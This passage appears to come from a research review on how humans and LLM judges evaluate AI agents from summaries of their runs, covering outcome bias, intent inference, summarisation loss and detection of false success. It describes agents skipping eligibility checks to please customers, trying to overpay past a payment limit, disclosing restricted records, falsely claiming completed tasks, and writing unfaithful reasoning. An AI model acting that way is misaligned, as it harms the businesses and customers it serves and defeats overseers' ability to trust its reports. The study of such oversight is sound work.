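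The results were far worse in another workflow, where an agent passed requests to a specialist agent with access to restricted records. In 73 cases the specialist disclosed something the person asking had no right to see, and in 70 of those the first agent passed it on. The three exceptions all came from one model. The specialist had a way to ask what the person was allowed to see, but did not use it for that in any of the 90 runs.

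The workflows caught 63% of the errors about the discount but only 4% of the disclosures. An agent that makes a serious error in half its runs would cause harm in 19% of runs if 63% of those errors were caught, and in 48% if only 4% were. A judge who sees only what left the company would credit the agent for errors that someone else caught, and might recommend it for a workflow where nobody catches them. Ma and colleagues avoid this by recording the error and the catch separately.

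### When judges know the odds

Many people would probably still judge by the outcome even if they had the whole record, along with the 5% and the $200.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. They knew the same odds as the physician, so they could learn nothing about the quality of the decision from the man's death.

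Students rated the decision higher after a success in 44% of the 140 pairs of ratings that differed only in the outcome, and lower in 9%. The rest were ties, in part because each student rated both versions and many remembered their earlier answer. Of the eight students asked whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but their own ratings showed the bias too.

A separate experiment used gambles, where nobody could suspect that the decision maker had extra information. In one, a man turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300. Forty participants rated his decision on a scale from −30 to 30. The average rating was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he got nothing.

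*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The average ratings after success and failure differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, a large effect. Even among people who said outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64 standard deviations.

Baron and Hershey point out that a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision if the judge doesn't know what the decision maker knew. Similarly, a judge who reads only "refund paid, no complaint" can reasonably think slightly better of the agent. But once the judge knows how many customers are ineligible and that the agent skipped the eligibility check, this customer's eligibility is no further evidence of how well the agent worked.

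A summary can hide a near miss because the outcome is good. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students and NASA staff rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure.

Information about near misses can make people less careful. In Dillon and Tinsley's later experiments, participants received data on the risk of failure, and some also learned of earlier near misses. Those who knew about the near misses felt the risk was lower and chose the riskier option more often. A developer who adds near misses to a summary could therefore make an agent look safer.

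Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and were more cautious when they saw it as one that almost happened. A summary can describe the same run as "the refund went through without problems" or "the agent paid without knowing whether the customer was eligible", and judges may well rate the run differently depending on which they read.

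All these judges were people, and LLM judges may not share their biases. But in Mohammadi's support desk, the LLM judge that saw every step also mostly ignored the agent's failure to read the refund policy when asked only about the reply.

### Would enough runs reveal the risk?

A shop with accurate results from thousands of refunds could work out the cost of skipped checks without a judge. Over 1,000 runs, an agent that never checks would lose about $10,000, give or take $1,400. But wrong refunds look like correct ones until somebody checks eligibility, so a shop whose agent never checks may not find out what it has lost.

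Rare, severe harms are a bigger problem. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance per run of wiping the order database, which would cost the shop $100,000. The expected loss is again $10 per run, but 1,000 runs will pass without an incident 90% of the time. It would take about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an incident, and each incident means losing the database. A record of 1,000 clean runs is statistically compatible with a risk as high as 0.3% per run, or an expected loss of $300 per run.

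Near misses can provide evidence of a risk much sooner than actual failures do. Suppose the agent deletes files without confirming their location in 1 of every 200 runs, and 1 in 50 of these deletions would hit the order database. The risk of hitting the database is then 1 in 10,000 per run, but 1,000 runs will contain about five unconfirmed deletions. Most likely none of the five will hit the database, so a judge would need to see the individual steps, not only the results, to object to them.

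Past results are also a poor guide when conditions change. If customers learn that the shop pays without checking, the share who are ineligible might rise from 5% to 30%, and the expected loss from $10 to $60 per run. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* makes a similar point about agents trained in simulation and then used in the real world. The simulation may understate some dangers, so it can be safer to tell an agent to avoid risky states, from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one, than to avoid only the unsafe states.

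Kang and colleagues tested agents on 20 airline tasks in which simulated customers invented reasons for changes that the policy forbids. The unguided GPT-5.4 agent made the forbidden change in 20% of attempts, and the agent with step-by-step guidance did so in 8.7%. With PolicyGuard, an earlier system that reviews each proposed change and can block it, the rate was 12.5%. Each figure comes from only 80 attempts, so the differences are rough.

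On ordinary airline tasks, however, the agent with PolicyGuard had a higher near-miss rate than the unguided agent, 32.5% against 25.4%. One possible reason is that PolicyGuard stops some forbidden changes even when the agent has skipped a check. To predict harm from skipped checks, a judge also has to know what other safeguards are in place and how often they work.

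## What the agent was trying to do

Some agents depend on safeguards more than others. When a payment tool rejects a refund of $900 on a $90 order, one agent notices its mistake and pays $90, while another looks for a way around the limit. The two runs may be identical up to the rejection, and the agents differ only in what they were trying to do.

### What intent means for a program

Here, an agent's intent is the aim that explains its choices and would predict them in other circumstances. An agent can have such an aim without consciousness, feelings or anything else like a human mind. A chess program aims to win in this sense, because when its opponent blocks one way of winning, it looks for another.

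Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) turn this idea into a test in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it been certain to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still start it if Alice were going to lose her car anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car, even though he knows that he will. Bob does intend to destroy it under a broader legal notion, indirect or oblique intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain.

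An experimenter can run a behavioural version of the test without access to the agent's beliefs, by securing the outcome in advance and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. When a user who feared a heart attack asked GPT-4 about chewing aspirin, it told the user to call the emergency number and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had been trying to get the user an ambulance.

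The behavioural test provably gives the same answer as the belief-based test if the agent makes the best choice for its goal however the environment changes, and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real agents come close to this at best. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, but more likely the added sentence made the request look more dangerous.

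An agent's aim can differ from its instructions and from the goal its designers rewarded. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent for CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went to the end, so the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. A second agent, trained with coins in many places, did not go to the end when the coin was in front of it.

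An outcome can also match an aim by accident. In an example from philosophy, Louis sets out to kill his uncle, gets so nervous on the way that he loses control of his car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to run anyone over. An agent's stated reason is only evidence of its aim, because the agent may leave something out or write something false.

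### Four refund agents

Suppose four agents each handle a request from an impatient customer who is eligible for a $90 refund. Each customer gets $90 and a polite reply.

| Agent | What it does | What its aim predicts elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Finishes both checks despite the customer's complaints, then pays $90 | It refuses ineligible customers |
| Careless | Verifies the customer's identity, never starts the eligibility check, and pays $90 | It pays some ineligible customers, whether they complain or not |
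| Seeks high ratings | Starts the eligibility check, cancels it when the customer complains, and pays $90 | It pays ineligible customers who complain |
| Tries to overpay | Finishes both checks, tries to pay $900 and then $450, and pays $90 after the payment tool rejects both | It overpays wherever the tool allows it |

All four agents end with the same final screen and the same outcome string. A judge who sees more of the run can pick out the careless agent most easily, because its run contains no eligibility check. Even a tally shows that the check is missing, but not whether the agent forgot it or decided against it. To find that out, the judge would need the agent's written reasoning, if it wrote any.

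The agent that seeks high ratings is harder to identify. A tally of every call it started gives V, C, R and A once each, and a list of calls in order gives V C R A, both the same as for the careful agent. But the careful agent's eligibility check returned a result, while the other agent's check stopped just after a complaint. To see this, a judge needs the customer's message, the cancellation and the order of the two. Sampled screenshots could easily miss the message or the cancellation. The agent might state the connection in its reasoning, for instance by noting that a delay could lose it a good review.

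When this agent pays an ineligible customer, the shop's loss is a side effect, as in the example of Alice's car. A judge who looks only for an intent to harm the shop would therefore find none.

The evidence against the fourth agent is in its two failed payments. A tally of completed refunds and a clip of only the last payment and the reply both leave them out. A tally that includes failed calls shows three attempted payments, but it would show the same for an agent that sent the correct amount three times over a bad connection, so the judge also needs the amounts and the error messages. An agent that had entered $900 by mistake would probably have corrected it to $90 after the first rejection. This agent had read that the order cost $90 but tried $450 after the rejection, which suggests that it was trying to pay as much as the tool would allow.

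The careful agent's record also shows that it finished the check while the customer was complaining, a detail most summaries would drop. This is better evidence of care than finishing a check that nobody objected to, but a summary that leaves out the complaint makes the two look the same.

### One run fits many aims

Even the full record of an agent's behaviour is not enough to determine what it was trying to do. The theory of this problem comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the task of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ng and Russell introduced it, and in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) they called its key difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that the observed behaviour is optimal under many different reward functions.

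Some of this ambiguity is trivial. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also points out that a reward function that gives the same reward for everything makes all behaviour optimal, including whatever the agent did. The more serious problem is that two quite different goals can call for the same actions in the setting where someone observed the agent. In any CoinRun level with the coin at the right-hand end, an agent that wants the coin and one that wants to reach the end can produce the same run.

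A preference judge has less information about an agent's behaviour than much of this theory assumes. Two of Ng and Russell's three algorithms start from the agent's entire policy, which specifies what it does in every state, while a judge typically sees one run from each side of a comparison.

How much one run reveals about an agent's aim depends on what happened in it. Suppose a judge thinks a refund agent is equally likely to be careful, careless or seeking high ratings. A careful agent always does the eligibility check, and a careless one does it half the time. A ratings-seeking agent does it for every patient customer but for only one in ten impatient ones. If the judge sees the check done (V C R A) for a patient customer, the agent is 40% likely to be careful, 20% careless and 40% ratings-seeking. For an impatient customer, those probabilities are about 63%, 31% and 6%. If the summary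 omits the impatient customer's complaints and the judge therefore assumes the customer was patient, the judge will put the probability of ratings-seeking at 40% rather than 6%.

Observing the agent in different settings narrows the possibilities much further. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) considers a person with fixed background preferences who works on many tasks, each with its own additional reward. A single task isn't enough to identify those preferences, but if two sets of preferences lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task, they differ only by a constant, which has no practical effect.

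*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) reaches a similar result for agents that are also rewarded for varying their choices. Such an agent sometimes takes inferior actions, and an observer can tell how much worse they are from how often it takes them. The observer can then recover the reward from the agent's behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors.

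Developers can produce this kind of evidence on purpose. The method in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) first measures how strongly a single run points to an intentional act. If the evidence is too weak, the method generates and analyses similar scenarios until it can draw a conclusion or reaches a set limit. For the refund agent, a developer could replay the request with an impatient customer who isn't eligible.

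The remaining ambiguity is sometimes harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that an observer need not find the true reward function if all the plausible ones lead to the same result in the intended application. If every customer were patient, for example, the shop would have no reason to care whether its agent wanted to follow the rules or to get good ratings.

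### The agent's own reasons

A judge that reads an agent's reasoning can detect misbehaviour that the agent's actions alone do not show. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses such a judge to separate harm the agent planned from harm it caused by mistake.

But stated reasoning may be incomplete or untrue. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) recounts experiments in which models frequently based their answer on a hint in the prompt and did not mention the hint in their reasoning. Models can also keep writing out reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found misleading reasoning in leading models without such hints. One typical sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that logically require different answers, and justifies it differently each time.

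The reasoning is still worth having. It tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and it is generally more faithful in models that reason at length before they answer. However, *Lie to Me* (2026) cites evidence that faithfulness depends on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure, so a developer who has found a model's reasoning reliable on mathematics problems can't assume it will be reliable when the model handles refunds.

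A developer can check an agent's stated reason by changing the fact it relies on, as *Position* (2026) describes. If the agent writes that it is paying because the customer is eligible, the developer can repeat the run with an ineligible customer. If the agent still pays, eligibility did not determine its decision.

Without such a check, an admission should usually count for more than a good excuse. Any agent might write that it is following the rules, whatever its aim, but one that is trying to follow them has little reason to write that a smaller amount might get past the limit.

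### How people weigh intent and outcome

In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) measured how much intent matters to people. His scenarios independently varied whether someone believed an action would cause harm, whether they wanted the harm, and whether it happened. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either thinks the heat will burn her partner's hand or thinks it won't, and she either wants to burn her partner or only wants to weld the metal. Her partner then either gets burned or happens to let go in time.

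This gives eight combinations, which Cushman applied to eight settings to make 64 scenarios. Each participant read eight scenarios online and answered one type of question about them, and 160 participants answered each type. The table gives the share of the variation in average ratings, within a setting, that each factor explained.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
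| How wrong was the behaviour? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does the person deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

People who assessed the behaviour itself paid little attention to whether the harm happened. Harm mattered much more to people who assigned blame or punishment, although the agent's belief still mattered most. A summary that gives only the outcome therefore removes most of what people use to assign blame or punishment, and nearly everything they use to judge whether the behaviour was wrong.

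The large share for belief matters for summaries of agents' work because a summary can leave out what the agent had read by the time it acted, which is the nearest equivalent of its belief. The agent that tried to pay $900 had read that the order cost $90, and a summary without tool results omits this.

In a further experiment, harm always occurred, but sometimes from another cause. For example, Jenny's partner lets go of the metal and then picks up a different piece of hot metal. Participants placed less blame on a person who had tried and failed to cause harm when the harm came from another cause than when nobody got hurt. By analogy, judges might be more lenient towards a blocked overpayment if the shop lost money that day for an unrelated reason.

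Cushman did not ask which of two people behaved better, a question closer to a preference judge's task. His scenarios also stated each person's beliefs and desires. A judge of an agent has to infer them, so intent may affect the judgement less in practice.

### Whether language models do the same

Language models take intent into account, but their judgments differ from people's. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models to rate how much responsibility or blame someone deserved on a four-level scale. The best model, Grok-4.3, gave the same answer as two psychology experts 58% of the time. The test includes only the questions on which the experts agreed, which were 87% of the original set.

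The researchers also altered the internal activity of five small models to strengthen or weaken the signal for factors such as intention and foreknowledge. Changing the signals for intention (whether the act was deliberate) and obligation (a duty to prevent the harm) most consistently shifted ratings in the way theories of human judgment predict. But every scenario ended badly, so the study cannot show how models weigh intent against outcome.

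*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) tests which motives a model infers when the text states none. In one scenario, an insurance company employee learns that colleagues have misled customers, and either keeps quiet or reports it. Between 8.5% and 16.3% of people, depending on the version, suggested that the employee wanted to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model, suggested this in at most 1% of its answers. The figure rose to between 55% and 93% when the researchers added a sentence that gave the employee a grudge, but changed little when they added a neutral sentence.

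In a related scenario about a doctor, four Claude models also gave a whistleblower lower ratings for malicious motives than people did, though the models weren't necessarily less accurate, since the scenario doesn't reveal the true motive. The lower ratings suggest that a model judge may need an explicit reason to suspect an agent. In the refund agent's case, the two rejected payments could be that reason, and a judge whose summary omits them would probably assume the agent meant well.

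Asking the judge to be more candid may not fix this. Wu and Shi read Gemma's internal activity and found only a weak signal of malicious motives, so there appeared to be little unreported suspicion to draw out. Gemma's ratings for good motives, however, were higher than its internal activity suggested.

Older results are mixed. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight human experiments on GPT-4 and three other models of the time. The models' agreement with people varied from one experiment to the next.

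### The case for judging conduct alone

Given how uncertain intent is, one could tell the judge to ignore it. The argument has four premises:

1. AI agents have no intentions.
2. Even if they have aims, one run cannot establish them.
3. An aim does harm only through what the agent does, so a judge who rates conduct misses nothing important.
4. Guesses about aims add error and bias to verdicts.

Whether AI agents have intentions depends on the definition. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (2026) cites a 2024 law article by Ayres and Balkin titled *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*. But some legal definitions require fairly little. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) discusses one under which someone acts with the intention of causing an outcome if they want it, believe the act might bring it about, and act because of that belief.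 This does not require planning. The paper argues that an agent directly rewarded for an outcome could plausibly be said to desire it, though it concedes that "belief" may be a stretch. A definition based on prediction avoids this difficulty, and the CoinRun agents show that even simple programs can satisfy it. The claim that AI agents lack intentions is more convincing for an agent that behaves erratically, because no single aim would predict what it does.

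A judge can act on probabilities, even though one run rarely establishes what the agent was aiming for. For example, a second attempt at overpayment makes an honest mistake much less likely. If nothing in the run distinguishes one aim from another, the judge should give intent no weight.

The claim that harm comes only through conduct is also true, but most of an agent's conduct happens outside the run that the judge sees. Young and Saxe (2011) describe a hunter who fires at a bird and hits a hunting partner. People generally forgive this hunter, but not one who aims at the partner. One good reason to treat them differently is that the second hunter is more likely to shoot at someone again. Similarly, the agent that tried to pay $900 would have cost the shop $810 without the payment tool's limit.

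A defender of the argument can answer that the attempt to pay $900 is itself behaviour, so the judge can penalise it without inferring the agent's aims. This removes much of the disagreement, but only if the judge sees failed attempts, abandoned checks and reactions to obstacles, which short summaries tend to leave out.

Guesses about an agent's aims add error, but telling a judge to ignore intent may not stop the judge from guessing. *Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) describes how people infer what someone was thinking from the outcome. A judge who sees only "refund paid, customer answered" may therefore assume the agent meant well. The guess is harder to correct if a summariser has already stated it as fact.

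The hardest case is an agent that finishes both checks but writes that it would have skipped one if the customer had complained. It did nothing wrong in this run, so the remark should not count if the verdict is only about how well the agent handled this refund, but it is relevant if the shop will use the verdict to choose an agent for thousands of other customers. Even then, it should carry less weight than an actual skipped check, because the agent might not really do what it wrote.

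## Summaries written by models and by the agent itself

A two-sentence written account of a run can preserve much of what shorter summaries lose, such as the order of the agent's steps, the result of each check and the reason the agent wrote down for paying. But a person or a model chooses what goes into it, and a judge who has only the account can't see what the writer left out or got wrong.

### Four things that can happen to a fact

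Suppose the refund agent again cancels its eligibility check, this time when an impatient customer complains and threatens to leave a bad review. It pays $90 without recording any reasoning. Another model summarises the run: "The agent handled the required checks and refunded $90, because it wanted to spare the customer a long wait."

| What the writer does with a fact | In the run | In the summary |
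|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | The agent pays $90 | "refunded $90" |
| Drops it | The customer threatens a bad review | Nothing |
| Makes it vaguer | The agent completes one check and cancels the other | "handled the required checks" |
| Replaces it with an inference or an error | The agent gives no reason for paying | "because it wanted to spare the customer a long wait" |

The motive in the last row is the writer's guess. It could be right, but the agent could equally have wanted a good rating, and the judge cannot tell that the writer guessed. The vague phrase fits a careful run as well as this one, so the judge has to fall back on a general belief about the agent, probably without noticing that anything is missing.

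An account that is sometimes false can still be better than no account. In the earlier example, where the agent checked 90% of its refunds, a judge who saw only "refund paid" had a mean squared error of 0.36. Suppose a writer reports every real check but also invents one in 30% of the unchecked refunds. A judge who believes every report then values 3% of all refunds at 1 instead of −1 and gets the rest right, for a mean squared error of 0.12. The writer would have to invent a check in more than 90% of the unchecked refunds before this judge did worse than the one who saw only "refund paid". However, all the mistakes are on unchecked refunds, which are the ones the shop most wants to find.

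### Summaries of summaries

When a record is too long for a model to process at once, the model can summarise it in pieces and then summarise the summaries. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 to do this with novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, and the books averaged more than 100,000 words. A program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised every passage, then groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until one summary remained, which usually took four rounds.

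People trained the model partly by comparing pairs of its summaries. They judged each summary against the text the model had received. Above the lowest level, that text was itself made up of summaries, so they never looked at the book. This saved time, because reading and summarising a whole book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks.

Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rate the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries got a 6, but its average rating was significantly lower than that of summaries written by people. Summaries of whole books also got much lower ratings than the model's work on any single step, because the final summary reflected the errors from every level.

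For example, in a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for "their hand". The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A judge at the next level, who reads the summary instead of the novel, would have to rate a sentence about the proposal as accurate.

The model also filled gaps with information from its training data. After the researchers renamed many of the characters in a Harry Potter book, it still replaced "you-know-who" with "Voldemort". A model trained on text about many refund procedures might also add an eligibility check that never took place to its summary.

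Omissions accumulate too. If each round independently keeps a detail with probability p, the detail survives n rounds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.9, a detail has a 66% chance of surviving four rounds. A judge who needs two such details, such as when a check finished and when the payment went out, gets both 43% of the time. For a detail to have a 90% chance of surviving four rounds, each round must keep it 97.4% of the time.

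Some details are more likely to survive than others, however. Suppose every round keeps the more prominent half of the details, and keeps each of the others with a probability of 80%. The first round still keeps 90% of all details. After four rounds, 70% of all details are left, but only 41% of the minor ones. A writer who doesn't know the shop's rule would probably consider a cancelled check a minor detail.

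Telling the writer what to look for helps. In a small test, Wu and colleagues added a question about the book to the prompt in every round. The final summaries contained the answer to 29 of 100 questions, compared with 10 when the model summarised without the question. But they had to rerun the whole process for each question.

They also suggest letting judges consult the original text when the summaries are confusing or contradict each other. They didn't try this, partly because of the model's limited reading length. Consulting the original would probably help more with errors than with omissions, since a missing fact rarely makes a summary confusing. Someone who doubts a statement can still use the intermediate summaries to trace it back, level by level, to the passage it came from.

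Models can now read far more at once, so they need several rounds of summarising less often. Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model from 2026, can take in 256,000 tokens, enough for an average book in the 2021 study. A single round avoids the compounding across rounds, but the writer still has to decide what to keep.

### Choosing which moments to show

A developer can also shorten a record by picking important moments and showing them unaltered. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select these moments with the agent's own estimates of value. Q(s, a) is the total reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then carries on as usual. The importance of a state is the difference between its best and worst actions:

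I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

For a self-driving car, the approach to the right motorway exit is important because missing it means a long detour. A city turn matters less if the next one is just as good.

Amir and Amir trained three agents on 200, 400 and 2,000 games of a version of Pac-Man. They summarised each agent in five clips and asked 40 people which of two agents they would want to play for them. The odds of choosing the better agent were 2.4 times as high with selected clips as with random ones, and 12 times as high as with clips from the start of play. The opening clips misled people most when they compared the best agent with the worst, which should have been the easiest comparison. The best agent seems to have taken more risks early on, and viewers judged it worse for that. A judge who reads only the beginning of a long log could make the same mistake.

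In one comparison, viewers chose the better agent significantly more often with the selected clips than with random ones, but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people consider a short summary sufficient because they don't know what it omits. In a second experiment, with 48 people, summaries that avoided near-duplicate clips helped with the hardest comparison. Participants often mentioned a clip in which a ghost caught the weaker agent.

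The method can leave out a mistake that the agent doesn't recognise as one. If a refund agent expects the same reward whether or not it does the eligibility check, its decision to skip the check has an importance of zero, and the judge never sees the clip. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a poor agent may not recognise the states that people would consider important, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents.

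*I Don't Think So* (2021) raises the further problem that two agents may find the same moments important and act alike in them, so their highlights look similar even if one is far better overall. The paper proposes showing the situations in which the two agents would act differently. This is attractive for a preference judge, because clips of two refund agents paying eligible customers don't show which of them would refuse an ineligible one.

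### What viewers could and could not predict

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020) later tested how much people learn from such clips. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards and showed each of 134 people one of four kinds of summary. People who saw selected clips picked the better agent in 2.1 of three comparisons on average, compared with 1.63 for random clips and 1.5 expected from guessing. The selected clips also helped people recognise what each agent was after, such as the large pills that make ghosts edible. Marking the parts of the screen that had influenced the agent's decisions made no significant difference to either task.

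Predicting what an agent will do next is harder. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) gave 147 people examples of an agent's actions and asked what it would do in situations the examples did not cover. In a simulation of HIV treatment with four possible actions, people were right 33% to 45% of the time, depending on how the researchers chose the examples. On a grid where guessing would give 20%, they were right 37% to 38%.

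The examples contained more information than people used. Algorithms given examples suited to their inference method predicted 67% to 100% of the same actions. On the grid, participants who described working out the agent's goal were right 66% of the time, while those who looked for similar examples were right 27% of the time, although these groups had only 20 and 11 members. A judge who watches a few clips may therefore correctly prefer one refund agent but still be unable to predict how it would treat an ineligible customer.

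Some of the difficulty is presentation. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that viewers sometimes couldn't tell which part of a clip was the highlight, so the researchers added fades around the key moment. In *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior* (Septon, Amitai and Amir, 2023), people understood an agent's preferences better when they saw both contrasting clips and a breakdown of the rewards the agent expected than when they saw only one.

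People prefer text summaries to clips, but may not learn more from them. In *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), GPT-4 Turbo read descriptions of 50 episodes by an agent in a simple grid world and summarised how it behaved. Of 192 people who compared such a summary with selected clips, 75.5% found the text better for understanding the agent. But readers of the text were not significantly better than viewers of the clips at matching a summary to one of three videos. On one of the three questions, the readers were significantly more confident but not significantly more accurate.

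Several participants liked that the text explained why the agent acted as it did. But GPT-4 Turbo had received only observations, actions and rewards, so it had to infer any explanation. It wrote that one agent avoids lava, "demonstrating awareness of environmental hazards", when the record showed only the avoidance.

Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning also checked the summaries. The summaries covered 81% of the points the students had made in their own descriptions, and the students accepted 82% of the points in the summaries, with half credit for partial matches. All three students who reviewed one agent rejected the claim that it often checks for walls. But they had watched only about two minutes of video, so some of the points they rejected could have been true of the other episodes.

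### The agent's closing message

An agent's closing message is also a summary, and the agent's rating depends partly on how the judge reads it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studies "false success", in which the agent reports that it has finished a task although the system's records show otherwise. In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has refunded $686, but the database contains no such refund. This is the reverse of a corrupt success, in which the agent reaches the right result in the wrong way.

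| Setting | Failed runs | Share in which the agent claimed success |
|---|---|---|
| Airline (τ²-bench) | 393 | 45% |
| Retail (τ²-bench) | 895 | 47% |
| Telecom (τ²-bench) | 442 | 3% |
| Personal apps (AppWorld) | 1,879 | 76% |

On τ²-bench, the rate ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The AppWorld figure comes from older models, such as GPT-4o. It also excludes runs that ended without a status report and agents that reported success every time they finished, so it isn't directly comparable with the others.

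Telecom may have the lowest rate because the simulated customer can see whether the phone works, which makes a false claim easy to expose. Advani treats this only as a hypothesis because only one setting was of this kind.

These rates limit how much a judge can learn from a claim of success. In the airline tasks, 78% of all runs succeeded. Even if every successful run ended with such a claim, reading one should raise a judge's estimate of the chance that the run succeeded to only about 89%.

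### How well judges detected false success

Advani asked five LLM judges whether the agent had completed its task and how confident they were, and turned the answers into a suspicion score. The paper measures the scores by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of faulty runs a detector catches against its share of false alarms, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random faulty run gets a higher score than a random sound one, with ties counting half:

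AUROC = P(s_faulty > s_sound) + ½ P(s_faulty = s_sound)

Suppose two false successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two real successes score 0.6 and 0.2. If we pair each false success with each real one, the false success scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

No judge scored above 0.65 on τ²-bench under any instructions, even when given a checklist or asked to go through the run turn by turn. The best result, 0.64, came from hiding the agent's closing message.

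| Judge | AUROC with the full run | AUROC without the closing message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 |

The test used only about 100 false and 100 real successes, so differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance, and stronger judges now exist. Still, the judges could see the tool results, and also giving them the full task specification did not raise the best score.

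The judges seem to have relied on confident wording. The paper also compares false successes with honest failures, in which the agent admitted that it couldn't finish. Both are failures, so a good judge should rate them equally incomplete, which would give an AUROC of about 0.5. The actual AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.30, meaning that the judge rated the honest failure as more likely to have failed in 70% to 82% of pairs. A preference judge with the same tendency would usually choose the agent that made the false claim. The effect remained when Advani excluded the most explicit admissions of failure. Mohammadi's step judge similarly accepted invented promises even though the record contained evidence against them.

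Much simpler programs did better. They count words and pairs of words in a run, give more weight to those that occur in few runs, and learn from labelled examples which ones go with false success. On τ²-bench tasks that were not in their training data, they reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. They learn the typical wording of runs that went wrong, but they can't check whether a refund was made. When Advani trained them on airline tasks and tested them on retail, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to about 0.69.

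Two of the paper's other comparisons are less convincing. It reports that a word-counting detector finds 72% of false successes when it flags a tenth of runs, while the best judge finds 13%. But the published precision figures imply that about 7% of the detector's test runs were false successes, compared with nearly half of the judge's. On the judge's test set, even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs would have found only about a fifth of the false successes. AUROC is the fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

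On AppWorld, the detectors scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54 at separating false claims of success from honestly reported failures. Both were failures, so a judge who correctly answered "not completed" every time would have scored 0.5. The detectors' score shows that they had learned to predict whether a failing agent would claim success, not that they could recognise failure.

### A diagnosis in place of the run

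A summary written to explain what went wrong can be useful even when it leaves out most of the run. *What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses short diagnoses to help train an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The agent attempts each task eight times, and an automatic reward shows which attempts went better than average. Ordinary training would reinforce or discourage every step of an attempt equally, although only a few may have mattered.

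To find those steps, a "teacher" version of the model also reads feedback on what happened and rescores the agent's actions. For each token of an action, the method computes

Δ = log P(token | history, feedback) − log P(token | history)

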